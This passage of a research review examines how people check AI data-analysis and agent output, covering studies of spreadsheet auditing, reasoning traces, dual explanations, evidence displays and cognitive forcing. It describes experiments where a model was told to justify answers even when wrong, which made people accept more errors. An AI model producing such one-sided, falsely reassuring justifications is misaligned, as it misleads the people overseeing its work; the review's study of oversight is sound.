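Average confidence in the results was highest with MUSE, at 5.80 out of 7. *MUSE* lists the other two averages as 4.20 and 2.60 without matching them to the groups. If they follow the order in which the paper introduces the groups, people with the raw log were more confident than people with layered summaries, despite succeeding much less often.

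### Approving a spreadsheet step by step

MUSE lets the agent run and alerts people when something looks suspicious, while PISTA, a spreadsheet agent for Excel, stops and waits for them. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that it is too late to review a spreadsheet once it is finished, because the agent's decisions have built on one another and the cells show only the results.

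Before starting, PISTA lists its planned actions and some assumptions the user can edit, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses whenever the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It bundles smaller operations into the same step because people who tried an early version found very small steps tedious. At each pause, a panel explains what the agent did and why, and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask a question, accept the step or request a change.

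When an edit affects later steps, PISTA redoes those steps in a new branch and keeps the original, so the user can switch between the two versions. This solves a problem with Stepwise and Phasewise, whose users avoided early edits because they could lose later corrections. If the manager asked PISTA to exclude refunds, they could still compare the totals with and without refunds.

Showing the formula also keeps the display short. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user sees a single formula with an explanation instead of 500 highlighted cells. That makes a wrong formula easier to notice, but it doesn't show where a correct formula fails. A formula that looks up each customer's region would look fine even though it finds nothing for customer D. ColDeco's summary rows would help find such failures because they pick out the rows where the formula behaves differently.

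#### What changed for users

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each used PISTA for one task and a plain version of the same agent for another. The plain version changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarized what it had done. The tasks, which each had five requirements, included looking up prices, calculating weighted revenue and removing duplicates.

| | PISTA | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
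| Share of requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of a request for changes | 13 words | 28 words |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The count of detected issues comes closest to measuring error detection, and it was only slightly higher with PISTA. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for this difference, and the count includes issues that the tool pointed out. They also don't report how many issues there were to find, so readers can't work out what share people caught. Because the agent worked live, one version may have made more mistakes than the other.

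The paper says, based on participants' own accounts, that they caught errors that a review at the end would have missed. One participant, for instance, said the steps drew their attention to a formatting decision that they wouldn't have thought to check. Such accounts are believable, but people can't know what they would have noticed with the other version. Even if PISTA did help them catch many more errors, this had little effect on the finished spreadsheets, which still failed to meet nearly half of the requirements.

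PISTA's users described the agent's work in more detail than users of the plain agent did (p = 0.015), so they may have understood it better. They mentioned more of the steps, formulas and reasons, whereas users of the plain agent talked mainly about its errors. But PISTA had just shown its users an explanation of every step, so some of them may have been repeating what they had read.

People wrote shorter requests for changes with PISTA because they could refer to a single step instead of describing the whole task again. They also seem to have needed fewer requests, averaging either 3.18 or 2.19 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 4.00 for the plain agent. Fifteen of the 16 people used branching, which let them explore changes, while only six used the display of formulas and cell ranges, the feature designed most directly for checking.

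Participants rated PISTA as significantly more helpful and felt more in control. Twelve said they felt more ownership of the result. Many also trusted it more, and one said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Another trusted it more even while checking by hand.

The results don't establish that this is a step toward calibrated trust, which is how Sabouri and colleagues describe it. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the output is. Trust rose while the share of requirements met barely changed, and the study didn't test whether people trusted the correct parts of a spreadsheet more than the faulty ones.

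In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve people check the web agent's answers with a new interface. It listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, much as PISTA does before it starts. People found errors faster than with the original log, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right than they were with the log (0.85).

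## Does showing the model's reasoning or justification help?

Suppose the assistant adds this note under the original sales result: "These totals are correct because the query matches each order to its customer's region, limits the orders to the period you asked for and adds up the amounts." The note defends the answer and sounds thorough, but its claim about the period is false, and it would steer the manager away from all three errors. A faithful paraphrase describes the query without defending the answer, so a colleague who reads SQL can check every phrase against the code.

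Data assistants often show something closer to a defense of the answer than a record of how the model reached it. A reasoning trace, the text a model generates as it works through a problem before answering, looks like such a record. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that models don't always follow their traces and that a correct trace is only loosely related to a correct answer. The paper adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead of the trace itself. An explanation written after the fact is even further from a record, because the model is giving reasons for an answer it has already produced.

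With a database query, the manager doesn't have to rely on any of these. A trace might correctly note that the first quarter runs from January to March, but the model might still write `month = 'Jan'` in the query. The database runs the query regardless of the trace, so a sensible trace can't replace an accurate description of the query.

### Answers that people can't check themselves

Palod and colleagues tested how explanations affect people who can follow them but usually can't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates to judge AI answers to math, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

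The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with an after-the-fact explanation, for which another model, DeepSeek V3, had instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong
- the answer with a dual explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

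| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | d′ (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

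People accepted the most wrong answers when they saw the after-the-fact explanation. They also rated it the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, in 83% of cases compared with 56.5% for the real traces. But V3 wrote these explanations for answers that R1 had produced, so they could not show how R1 reached them. Ratings of this kind evidently measure how satisfying an explanation is to read.

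#### Did only the dual explanation improve discrimination?

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the dual explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the traces were just as accurate overall and had practically the same d′, the measure of discrimination used for Rai and colleagues' experiment. People accepted more right answers and more wrong ones with the traces than with the dual explanation, so the two explanations differ mainly in how ready people were to accept an answer. The dual explanation had the lowest share of wrong answers accepted, and people accepted more right answers with it than with the answer alone. With the summaries, people also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, although the paper says only the dual explanation did this.

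None of these differences is reliable. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly 14 percentage points. The dual explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only seven points, and the paper includes no significance tests. The results are reason enough to pursue dual explanations, especially where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rechecking a right one, but they don't establish that dual explanations work or that traces don't.

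A dual explanation could plausibly help because a one-sided explanation gives only reasons to accept the answer, and a reader who can't solve the problem can't supply the objections. Palod and colleagues compare the dual version to peer review, where an editor weighs a reviewer's arguments for and against a paper. The objections should also be stronger when the answer is wrong. In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the objections only described mistakes someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or getting −1 where the correct value is 1. A reader who noticed that the AI had made neither mistake could safely accept the answer, but many participants couldn't have checked this. The study didn't test whether people weighed the arguments in this way.

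#### When a trace feels helpful

People detected far fewer wrong answers when they said a trace had helped them understand the AI's reasoning. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and detected only about 16% of the wrong ones, a figure calculated from the paper's percentages. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they detected about 78% of the wrong answers but also rejected nearly half of the right ones. When they found dual explanations helpful, they detected about 55% of the wrong answers.

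People gave these ratings after judging the answer, so those who had already decided it was wrong may have rated the trace lower for that reason. Still, about 56% of the answers were wrong when people found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% when they found it helpful. A muddled trace may therefore be a weak warning sign, which an assistant could remove by replacing the trace with a tidy summary.

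Explanations made less difference for people who already knew the solution. They judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation. People who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly with the answer alone, 51% with the after-the-fact explanation and 57 to 59% with the other three.

### Checking a worked solution

An explanation of an arithmetic problem is different because the reader can check each step. A reader can see that "12 + 7 = 18" is wrong whether or not the line reflects how the model produced its answer. Three studies used such problems to test whether better presentation helps people find mistakes.

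Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of writing out a solution. They used GPT-5 to solve arithmetic, logic and general-knowledge problems in every format, kept only problems where all six solutions were right, and then inserted a single mistake into some of the solutions. Fifty students each examined one problem in all six formats, some with a mistake and some without:

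| Format | Mistakes noticed | Sound solutions flagged | Faulty step located | Votes for "most confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 2 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 4 |
| Several attempts with a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 2 |
| A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 16 |
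| A series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 15 |
| A general template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 6 |

The last column shows which format people said, at the end, made them most confident when deciding whether to trust the reasoning. The plan and the smaller questions received 31 of the 50 votes, and plain reasoning received only four. Five people saw no difference. Yet people located the faulty step almost every time with plain reasoning, and little more than half the time with the plan. Lim and colleagues also stress that people raised more false alarms with the two formats that inspired the most confidence.

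The difference in false alarms is weak evidence, because two out of 26 and five out of 24 could easily differ by chance (p is about 0.24). The counts also include people who answered "I cannot determine", which isn't the same as reporting an error. The gap in locating mistakes between plain reasoning and the plan is much harder to explain by chance (p is about 0.004), but the inserted mistakes may not have been equally clear in every format. Of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan, none correctly identified the kind of mistake.

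People noticed at least 92% of the mistakes in every format, far more than in most studies of queries. They saw six solutions to the same problem, so a step that differed from the others would have stood out. The confidence votes compare whole formats, so they don't show that people were surest about the judgments they got wrong. When asked about individual solutions, people said they would rely most on plain reasoning (4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for the plan).

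#### Graphs, code and highlighted steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared a baseline of ordinary text with three interactive displays of the same reasoning. All three put the problem and a summary of its key numbers on the left and the solution on the right, and kept each variable's color the same throughout. One showed the solution as highlighted text a step at a time, another as lines of simplified code, and the third as a graph of connected values.

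The analysis covered 125 undergraduates, each of whom used one format to check ten solutions to grade-school math problems:

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

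People were significantly more accurate with all three interactive formats than with text, while the differences in time between pairs of formats could be due to chance. However, nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so someone who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, which is better than any group's average. A format that only made people more suspicious would have raised accuracy. Each person saw just one correct solution, so there were only about 31 chances in each group to see whether people also rejected correct solutions more often.

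The figures for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because being generally suspicious doesn't help people identify the wrong line. The graph's 19-point lead over text suggests that it did help people find mistakes. The reporting seems careless, though, because the paper gives the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, locating errors and time, which can hardly be right for all three.

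#### Clearer steps, three times the length

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried a similar idea with less encouraging results. The model writes each step to make sense by itself, with its goal, assumptions and an intermediate result. Users can click on a step to see which earlier steps it depends on, and if they find a mistake, the model redoes the solution from that point.

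Eighty people recruited online each checked four grade-school math solutions by Llama 3.3, two right and two wrong. The 37 who used the new design rated it significantly more useful and easier to use than the other 43 rated ordinary reasoning. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the group that read ordinary reasoning. Only 13 of the 37 recognized at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43. When people recognized a mistake, their feedback led to a correct solution 36% of the time with the new design and 60% of the time with ordinary reasoning.

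All of these performance differences could be due to chance (p is about 0.08 for recognizing a mistake), but they all favor the group that did not get self-contained steps. Schröppel suggests that length may have canceled out the benefits, because self-contained steps repeat their context, which made the responses about three times as long. The groups also read different solutions, written with different prompts, so the mistakes in one set may have been harder to see.

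### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less once we consider what people could check and what the explanation gave them to check it with. Zhou and colleagues' students could redo every calculation, and the interactive displays put the numbers from the question beside the steps that used them. This made it easier to check the steps against the question without adding to the argument. Schröppel's participants could also do the arithmetic, but the design gave them more to read and little new evidence.

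The type of mistake probably mattered too. Zhou and colleagues used solutions with inserted errors, such as a wrong operation or a miscopied value, while Schröppel used mistakes the model had actually made. Llama 3.3 solves about 95% of these problems, so its mistakes come from the few that are hard for it, which may also be hard for people.

Palod and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't check the steps, so they had to decide whether to believe the explanation as well. The one-sided version made them more inclined to believe. This account fits all four studies, but nobody has tested it by varying these factors in a single experiment. The studies also differed in their participants, how often the AI was wrong, and whether people compared several solutions.

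*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which proposes a workspace for correcting a model's reasoning, cites a study in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognize correct answers but could also make incorrect ones persuasive.

### From math problems to databases

None of these four studies used database queries, and the closest research on data analysis measured something else. Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2026), in *Effective use of open data portals for social good*, built an assistant that answers questions about public data from Texas. They chose to outline the steps behind an answer instead of justifying why it was correct, because justifications can make a system more persuasive and discourage people from thinking about its output. The assistant shows what it searched for, which tables it examined, a plain-English description of the SQL, and the data returned.

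In an experiment with 223 Texans, those who saw these steps were more effective at finding what they needed than those who didn't. The steps also improved what the researchers call representational fidelity, the extent to which people get complete, clear, correct and meaningful information from the system. *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display* (Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 84 people, in which fidelity also improved when a data assistant displayed its reasoning. There were signs that this indirectly improved people's results.

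These findings favor showing the steps, but finding information and rejecting a wrong answer are different skills. The Texas assistant would have been a good test of whether people can reject wrong answers, because it made some plausible mistakes. When the researchers ran 150 requests through it, 80% of the answers were right, and the errors included using a maximum instead of a sum and leaving out a filter.

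#### Tone and missing steps

One lesson that should carry over easily to queries is to avoid confident wording. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read an AI's reasoning about a moral question. Those who read it in a confident tone were less likely to notice flaws, even though their trust ratings didn't change. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), 68 participants checked factual claims and followed the AI's advice more often when its reasoning sounded certain and less often when it sounded unsure. Whether the reasoning appeared immediately, after a delay or on request made no significant difference. A data assistant shouldn't write "this clearly answers your question" unless a check supports that certainty.

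Omissions are likely to remain hard to spot as well. People in *Critical or Compliant?* noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details but only 39% of missing steps, and they flagged 15.5% of sound explanations. The study used moral judgments, which are very different from SQL, but its results match those from people reading descriptions of data analyses. If a trace never mentioned refunds, most managers probably wouldn't notice, however neatly the assistant displayed it.

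#### A dual explanation for a query

Dual explanations are the idea most in need of a test on queries, because they might help with that kind of omission. Suppose the manager has already corrected the month and the join. A dual explanation of the new result could look like this:

| Reasons it might be right | Reasons it might be wrong |
|---|---|
| The query covers January to March and keeps orders with no region | The totals include refunded orders, which the company may not count as sales |

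An accurate description of the query need not mention refunds. A model instructed to find faults might bring them up even if the manager forgot to ask about them. But it could just as easily flag currencies, time zones and duplicate records, and miss the refunds. Showing objections under every result could also lead people to ignore the objections or to reject good answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rejected about a third of the right answers even with the dual explanation.

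As with a list of assumptions, the assistant could show only the objections that matter for the current data. The manager can look up and act on a fact such as "North includes one refunded order worth 400", whereas "refunds may affect the total" is only an argument.

A fair experiment would give everyone the same accurate description of each query. One group would see nothing more, another would also see a defense of the answer, a third would see arguments on both sides, and a fourth would see only the objections that the data support. Everyone would judge a mix of correct and wrong queries, and some of the wrong ones would be missing conditions.

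## Do people use the checking tools they are given?

Suppose an interface helps people catch 70% of wrong queries when they open its checking tools, but they open them for only one answer in ten. If they choose those answers roughly at random, they will catch about 7% of the errors. Most experiments on these designs measured something like the 70%, because participants were asked to judge or correct the output. Virk and Liu also warned participants about mistakes and offered bonuses for finding flaws. The sales manager, by contrast, is trying to finish a slide deck, and nobody has asked whether North's 100 is right.

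People at work could also be more careful than people in a laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Three studies of experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs found much weaker evidence of this bias than other studies did, and four found none. The survey suggests that crowd workers with no stake in the answer have little reason to review it properly. But experts also know more, so they may find errors more easily without trying harder.

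### Three checks in sixty sessions

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people with no training in data analysis as they used ChatGPT, leaving it up to them whether to check its work. Each person did three tasks with data on movies or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better. They worked without a time limit until they were satisfied, then wrote down three to five findings.

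In 26 of the 60 sessions, people ended up with a false finding, a chart that was hard or impossible to use, or both. The researchers found only three attempts to verify the data, mostly questions to ChatGPT about its equations or how it had combined values. Yet eight participants expressed doubts about ChatGPT in the interviews. Two participants got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and earnings, but the charts showed opposite trends because ChatGPT had used yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other.

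The count comes mainly from what people typed, so it could miss someone who quietly compared a chart with the data file. The findings also had no consequences for the participants. Still, people tended to react only when something looked wrong, and a silent error in a tidy table gives them no such prompt to check. Many judged the output by how clear it looked. One participant called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each.

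### What people say they do

People say they are much more careful than this. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, matched to the population on age, income and other characteristics. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check.

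Many people said they check because they know AI makes mistakes or have caught it making one. Others said they were responsible for the result, feared embarrassment or had to follow a company policy. Those who don't check said their tasks were unimportant, they trusted the AI or checking defeated the purpose of using it. One said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some had checked at first but stopped as their trust grew.

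These answers probably overstate how often people check, because checking sounds responsible and the survey had just asked how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds it makes. The question also covered every use of generative AI. The most common method, which 25% of respondents mentioned, was to compare the output with other sources, such as a web search, but the manager couldn't use a web search to check what the company sold in the North region.

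Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, much like the data scientists in *MUSE* who relied on the tool unless a result looked wrong.

Respondents disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes but liked advice to verify results, and some wanted to know how. For the sales query, "Compare this total with all orders from January to March" would be more useful than "AI can make mistakes". However, the survey didn't measure whether the wording people liked would make them check.

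### Weighing effort against benefit

Skipping a check can be a reasonable decision. A check takes time now, and it pays off only if the answer is wrong, the check reveals the error and the error would have mattered. In a simple model, checking is worthwhile when:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of missing it > cost of checking

If 5% of answers are wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and each missed error wastes two hours, checking saves an average of three minutes per answer, not counting the time the check takes. If the check also wrongly flags 27% of correct answers, and each false alarm takes five minutes to clear up, the saving falls to about 1.7 minutes. A manager who expects the check to take longer than that has good reason to skip it.

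The manager has to guess most of these values, and the guesses are likely to be biased toward skipping the check. People seldom learn that a figure they accepted was wrong, so errors will seem rarer than they are. An error may also harm someone else who acts on the slide, rather than the manager.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) conclude that overreliance is partly "a strategic choice". When they made a task harder, people who saw the AI's explanations used them and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only its predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. A bonus for doing the task properly also reduced overreliance.

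*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports on five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations helped only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. By this reasoning, a plain-English description should be most useful to people who can't read SQL, because their alternatives take so much effort. People probably won't read a description that is as hard to follow as the query.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The same reluctance may explain why people using MUSE acted mostly on warnings that came with a ready fix.

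### Making a check cheaper

One way to save effort is to show people only the evidence they need. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI tool that extracts facts from documents into a table. The table covered three news articles about endangered animals, with entries such as a study's location and main finding. About 30% of the entries were plausible but wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned 162 people to one of three aids: the full article, the three passages that best matched the answer, or an explanation by a language model. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's averages for accuracy and acceptance:

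| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Errors detected (own calculation) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| False alarms (own calculation) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.08), but people given explanations caught far fewer errors. They also rarely flagged correct answers as wrong, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the other groups (d′ of about 1.8, compared with 2.0 for the full article and 1.9 for passages). The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers.

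This is partly because of how Irons and colleagues produced the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer. It still sometimes objected to a wrong answer. People given explanations also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people given the full article and 4.3 for people given passages.

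Retrieved passages were a better compromise because they saved time without recommending a verdict. But a short selection can leave out something important. For answers that listed or summarized several points, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate with the full article than with passages, but that difference wasn't significant.

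The study by Irons and colleagues doesn't show how often people would consult these aids by choice, because its results describe only people who used them. It excluded articles for which a participant hadn't opened the full text, or had opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers.

#### Opening the evidence where the agent left it

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) is meant to reduce the effort of checking the work of an agent that browses the web. In 96 recorded tasks, agents took about 12 steps on average, but only a quarter of those steps contained evidence for the answer. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter and highlight the relevant parts. It then opens them as live pages with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can change the location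 on the page and see the correct results.

Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four right and four wrong. They used HANSEL for half of the answers and an ordinary display with links to the sources for the other half. Both included the agent's full log.

| | HANSEL | Ordinary display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the final answer was correct | 130.4 seconds | 167.7 seconds |
| Correct final answer when the agent was right | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
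| Correct final answer when the agent was wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

People were significantly faster with HANSEL and reported less effort. The small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the accuracy measure combines noticing an error with finding the right answer. The evidence that confidence rose was much stronger (p < 0.001). Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

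The time HANSEL saves makes checking worthwhile when somewhat less is at stake. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and checking a wrong answer leads to a correction 64% of the time, the average across both displays. Ignoring false alarms, checking every answer saves time overall if a missed error wastes more than about 87 minutes with the ordinary display, or 68 minutes with HANSEL. For many everyday questions, a missed error would still waste less time than that.

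People opened HANSEL's evidence pages in all 56 tasks where the pages were available. But a researcher was watching and had asked them to submit correct answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led to more checking than in everyday use.

A sales assistant could similarly open the orders table with the query's January filter already applied. The manager could then extend the filter to March without having to find the table or write a condition.

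### Making people think first

Designers can make a check harder to skip instead of making it easier to do. One way is cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick judgment so that the person has to think, as doctors do with checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

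The researchers tested three forcing designs. In one, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or had no AI:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
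| Right ingredient chosen, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. Total accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so forcing may have led them to reject some good suggestions. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another.

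The finding that people prefer less demanding designs even when they perform worse with them is based mostly on a correlation. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. The average preference rating was 3.78 out of 5 for the immediate suggestions and 3.62 for the forcing designs, which wasn't a significant difference, although people did find the forcing designs more complex.

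#### Later tests

Later results are mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts. Before giving a final verdict, some had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. A control group clicked "Proceed".

People prompted to identify assumptions accepted significantly fewer wrong outputs than people prompted to consider changes, but none of the forcing groups differed significantly from the control group. People rated the two prompts together as most helpful, although this combination didn't produce the best results.

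A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reverses two of the original results. It ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order, so identifying assumptions seems to have made people less accurate. It also shows people as more accurate on flawed outputs than on sound ones. The simplest explanation is that the researchers accidentally modeled wrong judgments instead of right ones.

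*AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found signs that forcing helps such people less.

For the sales query, the assistant could ask "Roughly what do you expect for North?" before showing the result. A manager who remembers the 200 order from February would be more likely to question a total of 100. Asking first would also keep the manager from basing the expectation on the AI's own explanation, as an analyst in Gu and colleagues' study did. A question such as "Which orders shouldn't count as sales?" might remind the manager of refunds. Asking every time would become tedious, so the assistant could save these questions for figures going into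 a report.

### Checks that people don't have to start

Lee and colleagues propose showing independently derived views, meaning two results the system calculates from the same data in separate ways. For example, a chart could appear beside totals computed directly from the source table. The user doesn't have to decide to check, because any disagreement is already on the screen. They haven't tested whether people would notice a disagreement, so the interface should probably point it out.

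For the sales query, a second calculation could add up all orders from January to March without using the customer table:

| Version of the query | Sum of the regional totals | Separate total |
|---|---|---|
| As generated | 400 | 1,500 |
| Month corrected | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Join corrected as well | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Refunds excluded as well | 1,100 | 1,500 |

The comparison exposes both the wrong month and the lost order, which a link from the regional totals can't reach. But the two calculations have to be independent, because if the same model treats "first quarter" as January both times, both totals will be 400.

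Lee and colleagues caution that agreement shows only that two views are consistent. In this example, the totals agree while the query still counts refunds by mistake. Once the query correctly excludes them, the totals differ by 400. Unless the manager can see that this difference is a single refunded order, the check could lead them to undo the last correction.
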